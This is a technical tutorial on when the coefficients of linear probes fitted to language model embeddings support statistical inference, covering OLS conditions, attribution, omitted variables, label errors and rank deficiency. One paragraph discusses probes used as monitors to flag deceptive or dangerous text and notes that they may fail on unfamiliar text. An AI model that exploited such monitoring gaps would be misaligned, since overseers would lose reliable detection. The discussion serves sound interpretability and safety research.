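# When the coefficients of a linear probe on language model embeddings are statistically valid

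## Linear probes, least squares and attribution by coefficient

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts some quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. When the network is a language model, those numbers are its embeddings, the vectors that represent a token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole text. The term "embedding" covers both the output of models built to turn text into vectors and the hidden states, or activations, that a language model computes at each layer to predict the next token. The language model's weights stay frozen while a researcher fits the probe, so a given text has the same embedding at a given layer every time.

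Researchers fit probes to learn whether a representation carries some piece of information. Many also interpret the coefficients, attributing the prediction to the embedding dimensions with large coefficients. This interpretation relies on the theory of ordinary least squares (OLS), the method that chooses coefficients to minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Under certain conditions, the theory guarantees that the coefficients are right on average, that they approach their true values as the data grow, and that their standard errors are reliable.

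The target, which is the quantity to be predicted, can be almost anything recorded for each text. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted the birth years of named people from the embeddings of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They gave the model 8,000 prompts, each a name followed by "was born in 19", and recorded the 4,096 numbers that represent the last token of the name at layer 8. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), the target is the proficiency level, on the European CEFR scale, of a language learner's essay.

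Many linear probes are not OLS fits. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic classifier to a 0/1 label, with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses no regression and takes the difference between the average embeddings of two classes as the probe's direction. The guarantees below are for unpenalised least squares and do not carry over to other kinds of probe.

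### The least squares fit

Let $y_i$ be the target for example $i$ and $x_i$ its embedding, with a 1 added in front for the intercept. Stacking the $n$ examples gives a column $Y$ of targets and a design matrix $X$ with one row per example and $p$ columns, one for each embedding dimension plus a column of ones. For the birth-year probe, $X$ has 8,000 rows and 4,097 columns. If a researcher probes every token instead of one vector per text, a text of 200 tokens fills 200 rows.

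OLS picks the coefficient vector that minimises $\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top b)^2$ over all $b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations, $X^\top (Y - X\hat\beta) = 0$, and solving them gives the formula, which Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, derives in this form:

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The inverse exists only if no column of $X$ is an exact linear combination of the others. Each slope $\hat\beta_j$ is the change in the prediction when dimension $j$ rises by one unit and all other dimensions stay fixed.

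The normal equations make the residuals, the observed gaps between the target and the fitted value, exactly uncorrelated with every embedding dimension in the sample. Because this holds algebraically for any data, it is no evidence about the errors, the unobserved gaps between the target and the true linear function. Most of the conditions below concern the errors.

If the errors are uncorrelated and share one variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance matrix of the estimates is $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. Since $\sigma^2$ is unknown, it is usually estimated by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n - p$. Dividing by $n$ would underestimate it, because least squares chooses the coefficients that make these residuals as small as possible. The difference is large with embeddings. The birth-year probe had a mean squared error of 0.067 on the prompts used to fit it, for a target scaled to variance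 1. Dividing by $8{,}000 - 4{,}097 = 3{,}903$ instead of 8,000 roughly doubles that, to 0.14. The standard error of a single coefficient is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of $\hat\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$.

### Forms of coefficient attribution

Coefficient attribution uses a dimension's coefficient to assign the dimension credit for a prediction. The simplest form is the coefficient itself, $\hat\beta_j$, which is the same for every text. Multiplying it by the dimension's value, $\hat\beta_j x_j$, gives an attribution for one text. Another variant multiplies the coefficient by the value's deviation from its average, $\hat\beta_j (x_j - \bar x_j)$.

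In a two-dimensional example, the probe's coefficients are 2 and −1, a text's embedding is (1.5, 0.5), and the average embedding is (0.5, 0.5).

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | −1 | |
| Value for this text | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Average value | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Coefficient × value | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Coefficient × deviation from the mean | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Dimension 2 has a negative coefficient. Its contribution is small and negative by the product, but zero by the deviation because this text has the average value on that dimension. The two sums differ because they use different baselines. The products sum to 2.5, which is the prediction for this text minus the intercept, where the intercept is the prediction for an embedding of all zeros. The deviations sum to 2, which is the prediction for this text minus the prediction for the average embedding.

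For a linear model, the baseline is the only thing left to choose. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, examine three common requirements for attribution methods: the attributions should sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction, a feature that never affects the output should get zero, and the attributions for a sum of models should be the sum of their attributions. They show that any method meeting all three gives attributions equal to the model's gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on curvature. A linear probe has no curvature and its gradient is its coefficient vector, so each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its difference from the baseline.

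The mean has one clear advantage over zero as a baseline: adding a constant to a dimension doesn't change the attributions. If 10 is added to dimension 2 for every text, the slope stays at −1, the intercept absorbs the shift, and the predictions don't change. But coefficient times value for the example text goes from −0.5 to −10.5, while coefficient times deviation stays at 0. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes the same point about the coding of gender as a variable, and calls the mean a reasonable baseline for linear models. It also notes a drawback, which is that the mean of a 0/1 gender variable is half male and half female, a value no person in the data has. Similarly, an average embedding need not be the embedding of any text.

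The deviation form is also known as linear SHAP, after the method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory that divides a payoff among players by averaging what each adds to every possible coalition of the others. The 2017 paper derives $\beta_j (x_j - E[x_j])$ for a linear model by assuming that the features are independent, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula under the same assumption. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) states it for any linear model. Whether independence is needed depends on how the calculation fills in the features that are absent from a coalition. Linearity alone is enough if it uses their plain averages, but correlation between features changes the answer if it uses their expected values given the features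 that are present.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the dimensions have equal variance, a correlation of 0.8 and a linear relation to each other. If we know only that dimension 1 is one unit above its mean, we expect dimension 2 to be 0.8 above its own, so the expected prediction rises by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Knowing only that dimension 2 is at its mean leaves the expected prediction unchanged. Knowing both gives the full rise of 2. Averaging over the two orders in which we can learn these values credits dimension 1 with (1.2 + 2)/2 = 1.6 and dimension 2 with (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. Dimension 2 gets credit even though its value is average, because dimension 1 led us to expect a value above average. Embedding dimensions are generally correlated, so "the SHAP value" of a dimension is ambiguous unless the version is specified. Coefficient times deviation correctly describes the fitted function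 in either case.

### The standard error of an attribution

An attribution for a given text is an estimated coefficient times a known number, and its standard error is the coefficient's standard error times the size of that number:

$$\mathrm{se}\{\hat\beta_j (x_j - \bar x_j)\} = |x_j - \bar x_j| \, \mathrm{se}(\hat\beta_j)$$

Suppose both coefficients in the example have a standard error of 0.5. The attribution of 2 to dimension 1 then also has a standard error of 0.5, so its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is 4. If the attribution is instead the coefficient times the value, it is 3 with a standard error of 0.75, and the t-statistic is still 4. Rescaling a coefficient into an attribution therefore doesn't change the strength of the evidence. Any bias in the coefficient or error in its standard error carries over to the attribution in the same proportion.

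Dimension 2 has a deviation of zero, so its attribution is zero with a standard error of zero, however imprecise the coefficient estimate is. This assumes the average is known. If the relevant average is the population average and the sample only estimates it, the attribution's variance increases by about $\beta_j^2 s_j^2 / n$, where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of dimension $j$. With $s_j = 1$ and 1,000 texts, the standard error for dimension 2 becomes about 0.03.

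The standard error of the credit given to a group of dimensions, or to the whole prediction, also depends on the covariances between the coefficient estimates. Ding gives the general rule that, for any fixed vector $c$, the combination $c^\top \hat\beta$ has standard error $\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 c^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} c}$. Setting $c$ to the text's values on the chosen dimensions, and to zero elsewhere, gives the standard error of their joint attribution. In the example, the two products sum to 2.5. If the two coefficient estimates are uncorrelated, the sum has a standard error of 0.79. If their correlation is −0.8, as happens when the dimensions have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.57. This is less than the 0.75 of the first product alone, so a probe can estimate a total more precisely than one of its parts.

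### The conditions and what each one buys

Everything so far about standard errors presupposed that the errors behave. The full list of conditions is short.

1. Linearity: the target equals a linear function of the embedding plus an error.
2. Zero conditional mean: the error averages zero at every value of the embedding.
3. Full rank: no embedding dimension is an exact linear combination of the others and the intercept.
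4. Homoscedasticity: the error has the same variance at every value of the embedding.
5. No autocorrelation: the errors of different examples are uncorrelated.
6. Sampling: the examples are independent draws from one population, without values so extreme that averages fail to settle down.
7. Normality, which is optional: the errors follow a normal distribution.

Assuming linearity alone restricts little, because any target equals any linear function of the embedding plus an error. If the error also has mean zero conditional on the embedding, the average target at each embedding must be exactly a linear function of that embedding.

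Different guarantees depend on different conditions in the list, so if one condition fails, some guarantees usually still hold. In the table, "unbiased" means that the estimates equal the true coefficients on average over repeated samples, and "consistent" means that they converge to the true coefficients as the number of examples grows. The t-tests use the usual standard errors.

| Condition | Unbiased | Consistent | Usual standard errors | Gauss–Markov theorem | Exact t-test | Approximate t-test |
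|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zero conditional mean | yes | weaker form | yes | yes | yes | weaker form |
| Full rank | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Homoscedasticity | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No autocorrelation | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sampling | no | yes, or weak dependence | no | no | no | yes |
| Normality | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

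The "weaker form" requires only that the error be uncorrelated with each dimension, so the error can still average above zero at some embeddings and below zero at others. "Weak dependence" means that examples may be related as long as the relation fades between distant ones. The sampling row has many "no" entries because the theory can treat the embeddings as fixed and let only the errors vary. The error must then have zero mean given the embeddings of all the examples. If the examples are drawn independently, it is enough for each error to have zero mean given its own example's embedding. Both large-sample columns, for consistency and the approximate t-test, also assume that the number of dimensions stays fixed as the number of examples grows.

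In an example from outside language models, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) checks its regression against two lists of assumptions from Fumio Hayashi's econometrics textbook. The coefficients are unbiased if the model is linear, the errors have zero mean given the regressors, and the regressors have full rank. They are consistent and approximately normal if the model is linear, the samples are independent, the errors are uncorrelated with the regressors, and a rank condition holds in the population. In this regression the errors have unequal variances, so the usual standard error formula does not apply, but the coefficients are still unbiased, consistent and approximately normal.

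The Gauss–Markov theorem, in the fourth column of guarantees, is the classical argument for using least squares. Under conditions 1 to 5, no other estimator that is linear in the targets and unbiased has a smaller variance for any single coefficient or fixed combination of coefficients. Attributions are such combinations, so the theorem covers them too. The theorem holds because any other linear unbiased estimator equals the OLS estimate plus an extra term, and unbiasedness makes that term uncorrelated with the OLS estimate. The other estimator's variance is therefore the OLS variance plus the variance of the extra term, which cannot be negative.

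The theorem's restriction to unbiased estimators matters for probes because an embedding can have thousands of dimensions, each of which is a covariate. Ding notes that with many covariates, a biased estimator can do better if its variance is small enough. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, is biased, so the theorem's comparison excludes it. The theorem also doesn't establish that the best unbiased estimate is accurate.

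Normality is the least important of the assumptions. With normal errors, the t-statistic exactly follows a t distribution with $n - p$ degrees of freedom at any sample size. Without them, the same test is still approximately right in large samples. In a simulation with a single regressor and 5,000 repetitions, Ding replaced normal errors with strongly skewed exponential ones. The estimates still formed a bell curve around the true value, and the usual standard error was close to the real one. When the variance of the errors depended on the regressor instead, the estimates still formed a bell curve, but the usual standard error was too small. Equal variance therefore matters more than normality, at least when there are few regressors.

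### Three claims that a probe may support

A fitted probe can serve as evidence for three different claims. The first is that the probe can predict a person's birth year with a small error from the embedding of a new name. The second is about a population coefficient, which is how much the target rises per unit of a given dimension, across all prompts of this kind, when the other dimensions are held fixed. This claim includes a confidence interval for the coefficient. The third, stronger claim is that the language model itself uses the direction given by the coefficients when it completes the sentence.

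The claim about prediction needs only a test on examples not used to fit the probe. The claim about a coefficient needs the conditions listed above. The claim about the network needs an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation inside the model and observes how the output changes.

Accurate prediction does not show that a probe's coefficients are valid. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* describes a case in which a target depends on the product of education and experience. A tree-based model learns the product and attributes the prediction to those two features. A logistic regression cannot represent the product, so it spreads the attribution across education, experience and whatever correlates with them. The two models can make identical predictions on held-out data, so comparing their accuracy does not show which attribution is right. Conversely, a coefficient can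 be clearly different from zero even when its dimension predicts very little. In a sample of a million independent tokens, a dimension with a correlation of 0.01 with the target has a t-statistic of about 10 in a one-variable regression, but it accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the target's variance.

Published work most readily goes wrong by treating a probe's coefficients as evidence of how the network computes. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) asks how language models compose jealousy out of factors such as another person's superiority and the relevance of the matter to oneself. It projects each hidden state onto a direction for jealousy and a direction for each factor, then regresses the jealousy score on the factor scores by OLS at each of the middle and late layers. It takes the standardised coefficients and their p-values as the relative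 "decision weights" of the factors. But the target and the regressors are all readings of the same hidden state, so the coefficients describe how those readings vary together over a set of texts. They could be the same whether or not any later layer combines the factors into jealousy. The study includes a placebo factor, which guards against some statistical artefacts but doesn't test whether the network combines the factors. Even a close fit to the target doesn't show that the network uses the probe's direction. The OLS probe for birth years fitted its prompts better than the alternatives that Emneby and colleagues tried, yet intervening along its direction brought the model's answers no closer to the intended decade.

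Some uses of probes require only that the probe predict well. A monitor, for example, is a probe that runs alongside a language model and flags activations that resemble those of, for example, deceptive or dangerous text. If its users judge it solely by how often it is right on held-out examples, it doesn't need unbiased coefficients, standard errors or a full-rank design matrix, and a penalised fit will work at least as well as OLS. However, the held-out examples must resemble the text the monitor will be used on. The probes in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* failed when moved from one collection of learners' essays to another, and nobody could have predicted this from valid standard errors on the first collection.

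## Zero conditional mean: what the coefficients estimate and when they are biased

OLS is unbiased under linearity, full rank and zero conditional mean, the condition that the error averages zero at every embedding. To prove this, substitute $Y = X\beta + \varepsilon$ into the OLS formula:

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top (X\beta + \varepsilon) = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \varepsilon$$

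The estimate equals the true coefficient vector plus a weighted sum of the errors. The weights depend only on the embeddings, so we can hold the embeddings fixed and average over the errors:

$$E[\hat\beta \mid X] = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top E[\varepsilon \mid X] = \beta$$

The proof uses nothing about the variance of the errors or the correlations between them, so unbiasedness doesn't depend on either.

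The last step requires each error to have mean zero given the embeddings of all the examples, not only its own. The two conditions are equivalent for independently sampled texts, but not for tokens within a generated text. Suppose the target at each token depends partly on which token the model samples next. The sampled token enters the context of every later token and changes their embeddings, so the error at one position is related to later rows of $X$. The estimates are then biased in small samples, even if each error has mean zero given its own embedding.

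### The best linear predictor

The weaker form of the condition, an error uncorrelated with every embedding dimension, holds automatically if we define the coefficients as those of the best linear predictor, the linear function of the embedding with the smallest mean squared error in the population. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

$$\beta = E[xx^\top]^{-1} E[xy], \qquad E[x(y - x^\top\beta)] = 0$$

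The second equation is the population version of the normal equations. Because $x$ includes a 1 for the intercept, the error has mean zero overall and is uncorrelated with every embedding dimension, whatever the true relation between target and embedding.

Ding gives an example in which this weaker condition holds and zero conditional mean fails. The target is $y = x^2$ plus independent noise, with a single regressor $x$ spread evenly over some range. The best linear predictor depends on the range:

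| Range of $x$ | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | −1/6 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | −1/6 | −1 |

In the first row, the error is uncorrelated with $x$, but it averages −1/3 at $x = 0$ and 2/3 at either end. All three rows come from the same curve, yet a researcher could report a positive slope, a negative slope or none.

The OLS coefficients converge to those of the best linear predictor as the number of examples grows. They aren't exactly unbiased in a finite sample, because the last step of the unbiasedness proof fails when the error's mean varies with the embedding.

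### Structural and assumption-lean readings of a coefficient

Statisticians disagree about whether the coefficients of a best linear predictor are useful when the true relation is curved. On the structural view, a coefficient should describe a fixed relation between the target and the embedding, so it should be the same whichever texts a researcher samples. This requires the average target value at each embedding to be an exactly linear function of the embedding. The relation need not be causal, since an embedding can predict a person's year of birth without causing it.

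Exact linearity is a demanding assumption for a probe. The average of a 0/1 label is a probability, so it must stay between 0 and 1, but a linear function with a non-zero slope eventually leaves that range. Birth years within one century have the same problem because their average is also bounded. Research on language models hasn't settled whether representations are linear. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* notes strong accounts of both linear representations and curved ones, known as manifolds.

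The assumption-lean view does without linearity. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, treat the coefficients as properties of the joint distribution of regressors and target, which exist whether or not any linear model is true. They build on work by the econometrician Halbert White, who showed in 1980 that robust standard errors remain valid in large samples under nonlinearity as well as under unequal variances. Their central step is to split the target into three parts:

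$$y = x^\top\beta + \eta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta(x)$, the nonlinearity, is the gap between the true average at $x$ and the best linear predictor, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise around the true average. Only the noise has mean zero at every $x$.

Under this view, Buja and colleagues prove that the coefficients depend on the distribution of the regressors if and only if the true average of the target given the regressors is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes this dependence to the combination of a wrong functional form and random regressors. For a probe, the mix of texts determines the distribution of the regressors. Two research groups could probe the same model at the same layer for the same quantity, one using news and the other fiction, and obtain different coefficients without either having made a mistake. With one regressor, comparing its range in the two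 collections would explain the disagreement, but with thousands, the joint distributions of the embeddings can differ even when every dimension has the same mean and variance in both collections.

A narrow range of texts can also make a curved relation look linear, because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. A probe fitted to prompts that share one template may have small, patternless residuals, but adding other templates may then reveal the curvature.

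Under nonlinearity, a coefficient is a weighted average of slopes between pairs of examples, where pairs that lie further apart count for more. With several dimensions, the slopes use the part of dimension $j$ that the other dimensions do not linearly predict. The coefficient is no longer the average change in the target when one dimension rises by a unit and the others stay fixed. The statistician David Freedman objected in 2006 that he saw no reason to care about the variance of an estimate of the wrong parameter. Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter isn't wrong but needs this different interpretation.

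With $y = x^2$ and no noise, the slope between two examples $x$ and $x'$ is $(x^2 - x'^2)/(x - x') = x + x'$. If both values come from the range 0 to 1, these slopes average 1, and the coefficient fairly summarizes a relation that always rises. If the range is −1 to 1, positive and negative slopes cancel to an average of 0, so the coefficient doesn't show that $y$ depends strongly on $x$.

The assumption-lean reply supports a claim about a stated population of texts, such as "across prompts from this template, the target rises with this direction". It doesn't support a claim about how a model represents birth years in general, which requires evidence that the coefficients remain stable when the texts change.

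A probe may also fail on new texts for reasons other than curvature. In the study of learners' essays, the probes that failed on other corpora included networks with a hidden layer, which can fit a curve. This suggests that the relation between embedding and label differs between corpora, perhaps because the topics or raters differ, but a flexible probe can also fail in regions where it had no training texts.

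### Targets that the network itself produces

Unlike most regressions in statistics, a probe can have the network's own output as its target, such as the logit of a token, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. The computation is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same logit. If the embedding contains everything that the rest of the network uses, the noise $\varepsilon$ is zero and the whole error is curvature.

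At the last layer, the probe's target can be exactly linear in the embedding. Most language models compute a token's logit by normalising the final hidden state and multiplying it by a fixed vector of weights for that token. A linear probe that predicts this logit from the normalised state recovers those weights exactly, with zero residuals, if the design matrix has full rank. The logit is nonlinear in the state before normalisation, because normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size.

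At an earlier layer, such as layer 8, the last token's embedding does not determine the output on its own, because later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens. Two prompts could have the same embedding at the last token and still produce different logits. The target is then noisy given the embedding, even though the prompt determines it exactly. If the target comes from text that the model samples, it is random even given the prompt.

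Without noise, refitting the probe on the same prompts gives exactly the same coefficients every time. The estimates vary only because a different sample of prompts would cover different parts of the curve. As Buja and colleagues show, the coefficients still follow a bell curve in large samples, with a variance that depends on the squared nonlinearity:

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{n} E[xx^\top]^{-1} E[\eta(x)^2 \, xx^\top] \, E[xx^\top]^{-1}$$

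If we fit a line to $y = x^2$ using 100 values of $x$ drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the slope has a standard error of 0.032. The usual formula gives about 0.026 because it treats the curvature as noise of constant variance. Robust standard errors correct this underestimate in large samples.

A standard error makes sense here only if the prompts are a sample from a larger set. If a researcher cares only about a fixed list of prompts and has run them all, the coefficients describe that list without sampling error. They still describe how the output varies across prompts, which can differ from how the output responds to an intervention, as Emneby and colleagues found with the birth-year probe.

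### Omitted variables

A probe can also miss a variable that affects the target and is related to the embedding. Suppose the target depends on two variables, and the second is related to the first:

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = \delta x_1 + u$$

Here $u$ is the part of $x_2$ that is uncorrelated with $x_1$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (\beta_1 + \delta\beta_2)\, x_1 + (\beta_2 u + \varepsilon)$$

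The new error, in the second bracket, is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so regressing $y$ on $x_1$ alone estimates $\beta_1 + \delta\beta_2$. For example, if $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ plus noise and $x_2 = 0.5x_1$ plus noise, the estimated slope approaches $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ as the sample grows, which is twice the coefficient of $x_1$ in the full equation.

The slope of 2 is correct for predicting $y$ from $x_1$ alone, but biased as an estimate of how $y$ changes with $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed. If the noise terms are independent of $x_1$, the short regression still satisfies zero conditional mean. Ding shows that the formula also holds exactly within any sample when OLS estimates replace the population coefficients. For an embedding, the coefficient of dimension $j$ shifts by $\delta_j\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the omitted variable's coefficient in the full regression and $\delta_j$ is the coefficient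 of dimension $j$ when we regress the omitted variable on the whole embedding.

Text length is a likely source of bias. Suppose raters score essays for proficiency but add 0.3 points per hundred words, even when the writers are equally proficient. Suppose also that essays are on average 50 words longer for each one-unit increase in dimension $j$, with the other dimensions fixed. The coefficient of dimension $j$ then includes $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ points that reflect the raters' preference for length. Adding length to the regression removes this part unless length is an exact linear function of the embedding. In that case, the extra column breaks the full-rank condition, and no regression on these texts can separate the effect of length from that of the embedding.

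If a dataset was assembled so that its true statements are mostly about geography and its false ones mostly about medicine, topic predicts the label without influencing it. A probe that had a perfect measure of truth among its dimensions would give topic no weight. But embeddings measure a text's content with error, and when truth is measured imperfectly, topic adds information about the label, so the probe gives weight to the dimensions that encode topic. Balancing the topics across true and false statements removes this reason for the weight. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes a split-sample correction for measurement error in embeddings, but it fails when the errors are not idiosyncratic.

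Researchers also create omitted variables when they fit a probe on only some of the embedding's dimensions. A probe on the 100 most predictive dimensions omits thousands of others, and each coefficient includes part of the effect of every omitted dimension that correlates with its own. A dimension's coefficient can even change sign between the small probe and the full one. Both coefficients can be correct, because the first is estimated holding only the 99 other selected dimensions fixed, and the second holding all other dimensions fixed. Principal components avoid this problem because they are uncorrelated combinations of the dimensions, so dropping some leaves the coefficients of the rest unchanged.

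Reading only one token position has the same effect. The birth-year probe used the last token of each name and left out the embeddings of the earlier tokens. Those embeddings are correlated with the last token's embedding, because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. If they carry information about the birth year that the last token's embedding lacks, the last token's coefficients pick up part of its effect.

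A researcher who suspects an omitted variable but can't measure it can still ask how strong it would have to be. Ding presents a formula from Cinelli and Hazlett that expresses the bias through two shares of variance. Dividing it by the usual standard error gives

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\mathrm{se}} = \sqrt{(n-p)\, R_y^2 \, \frac{R_j^2}{1 - R_j^2}}$$

The omitted variable explains a share $R_y^2$ of the variance in the target that the probe's dimensions leave unexplained, and a share $R_j^2$ of the variance in dimension $j$ that the other dimensions leave unexplained. Suppose both shares are 1%. For the birth-year probe, with $n - p = 3{,}903$, the bias is 0.6 standard errors, so a confidence interval would usually still contain the true coefficient. For a probe on a million independent tokens, the bias is 10 standard errors, because the larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the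 bias.

### Errors in the labels

Labels contain mistakes, and their effect depends on whether they are related to the embedding. If the recorded target equals the true target plus a mistake that averages zero at every embedding, the mistake becomes part of the error term, so the coefficients stay unbiased but their standard errors grow.

Random mistakes in a 0/1 label bias the slopes, because a mistake can only raise a 0 or lower a 1. If an annotator flips 10% of labels at random, the average recorded label is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the true average. Every slope shrinks by 20%, so the ratios between slopes don't change.

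Mistakes that vary with the text do more harm, and they are a serious risk when a language model supplies the labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out the problem for economists who use such labels in regressions. When the label is the target, the bias in the coefficients equals the coefficients from regressing the annotator's mistakes on the same regressors:

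$$\beta_{\text{LLM labels}} = \beta_{\text{true labels}} + \lambda$$

In a probe, the regressors are embeddings of the text that the annotator read. The embedding probably encodes anything that misleads the annotator, such as length, dialect or an emotional topic, so $\lambda$ is unlikely to be zero.

Coefficients can be biased even when the labels are highly accurate. For example, an annotator might label 5,000 short comments and 5,000 long ones, with 20% of each group toxic. If it labels every short comment correctly but marks 500 non-toxic long comments as toxic, its accuracy is 95%. A regression of its labels on length would still estimate that long comments are 10 percentage points more likely to be toxic, with a t-statistic of about 12, when the true difference is zero.

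Ludwig and colleagues had four OpenAI models label the policy area of 10,000 bills from the US Congress under various prompts, then regressed the labels on facts about each bill, such as the sponsor's party. The coefficients varied substantially with the model and the prompt. When they regressed stock returns on labels of financial headlines, some combinations of model and prompt gave coefficients with opposite signs. Agreement between models would be weak evidence that the labels are correct, because different language models share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes.

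Their remedy is a validation sample, a random subset of the texts that people label using the procedure the researcher would use for every text if they could afford to. The researcher subtracts these labels from the language model's labels to get the model's mistakes, regresses the mistakes on the regressors to estimate $\lambda$, and subtracts that estimate from the original coefficients. The corrected estimates are consistent and asymptotically normal. Resampling both sets of texts gives their standard errors.

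The correction works only if the validation texts are a random sample of the texts in the regression, because mistakes on easy or short texts are a poor guide to mistakes on the others. The human labels must also be an acceptable standard of truth. If people share the annotator's bias towards long texts, the correction does not remove that bias.

In simulations, Ludwig and colleagues drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, regressor, model and prompt. The uncorrected coefficients were often badly biased. The corrected coefficients were close to unbiased, and their 95% intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. The corrected coefficients also had a smaller mean squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the language model's labels still added information.

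Those regressions had few regressors, and a probe may have thousands. Regressing 250 mistakes on 4,096 dimensions has no unique solution. However, the embeddings are known for all $n$ texts, and only the mistakes $\Delta_i$ are confined to the $m$ validation texts. A researcher can therefore estimate the two parts of the OLS formula from different samples:

$$\hat\lambda = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{validation}} x_i \Delta_i$$

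This estimate equals the full-sample bias on average over random validation samples, but it can be very noisy. Suppose the annotator is wrong on 5% of 8,000 texts, the probe's residual variance is 0.1, and people check 250 texts. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the values of a dimension, the correction to its coefficient has a standard error about four times that of the uncorrected coefficient. Checking a few directions chosen in advance is more realistic than correcting every dimension.

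A researcher could instead treat the language model's labels as the target. The labels then have no error by definition, and the probe predicts how a particular model answers a particular prompt. Ludwig and colleagues object that this avoids the question of interest, since the findings may change with the next model or a reworded prompt.

### What residuals and specification tests can reveal

A plot of residuals against fitted values can show curvature as a bend and unequal variances as a changing spread. RESET, a common specification test, checks for curvature more formally by adding the squared fitted value to the regression and testing whether its coefficient differs from zero. This suits probes because it needs only one extra column, whereas adding all the squares and pairwise products of 4,096 dimensions would need 8.4 million. RESET can miss curvature that is unrelated to the fitted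 value.

Another test is to refit the probe with more weight on some texts, chosen by their embeddings. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a correctly specified model as one whose coefficients do not depend on the distribution of the regressors, so if the reweighting changes the coefficients by more than sampling error, the linear form is wrong.

All these checks weaken when a probe has many dimensions. Buja and colleagues cite Enno Mammen's result that with many regressors, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors look like. The birth-year probe has about half as many coefficients as examples, so the fit absorbs about half the variance of the errors, and it can absorb curvature too. Residuals on held-out texts are more informative because the probe wasn't fitted to those texts, although they also contain the error in the estimated coefficients.

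These plots generally don't reveal omitted variables. In the example with a slope of 2 instead of 1, the error of the short regression is $2u + \varepsilon$. If $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent of $x_1$, this error has mean zero and constant variance at every value of $x_1$, so the data look exactly like data from a correct model with a true coefficient of 2 and more noise. Checking whether the residuals correlate with $x_1$ doesn't help, because the normal equations force that correlation to zero in any sample. The plots also don't reveal annotator mistakes that are linear in the embedding. An omitted variable with a curved relation to the embedding can produce a bend, but the bend doesn't identify its cause.

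A researcher who has recorded the omitted variable can plot the residuals against it to check for bias. If a toxicity probe's residuals rise with text length, the probe has left out something related to length. The lack of a trend is only weak evidence that the coefficients are unbiased, because when length is an exact linear function of the embedding, the residuals are uncorrelated with length by construction, even if the coefficients include its entire effect.

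## Full rank: exact and near dependence among embedding dimensions

Without full rank, the inverse in the OLS formula doesn't exist. Some non-zero vector $v$ then satisfies $Xv = 0$, and adding any multiple of it to the coefficients leaves every fitted value unchanged:

$$X(\hat\beta + cv) = X\hat\beta + cXv = X\hat\beta$$

Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the data equally well. The fitted values are unique, but the coefficients are not.

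Suppose three embedding dimensions sum to zero in every text, and the target equals $2x_1 - x_2$. Adding the same number to all three slopes doesn't change any prediction, so slopes of (2, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) fit the data equally well.

Statistical software still returns an answer. R's `lm` function drops a column, which amounts to setting its coefficient to zero, and the order of the columns determines which one it drops. NumPy's `lstsq` and scikit-learn's `LinearRegression` return the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. In the example, the possible answers are:

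| Solution | Slope 1 | Slope 2 | Slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop dimension 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Drop dimension 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop dimension 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimum norm | 1.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 |

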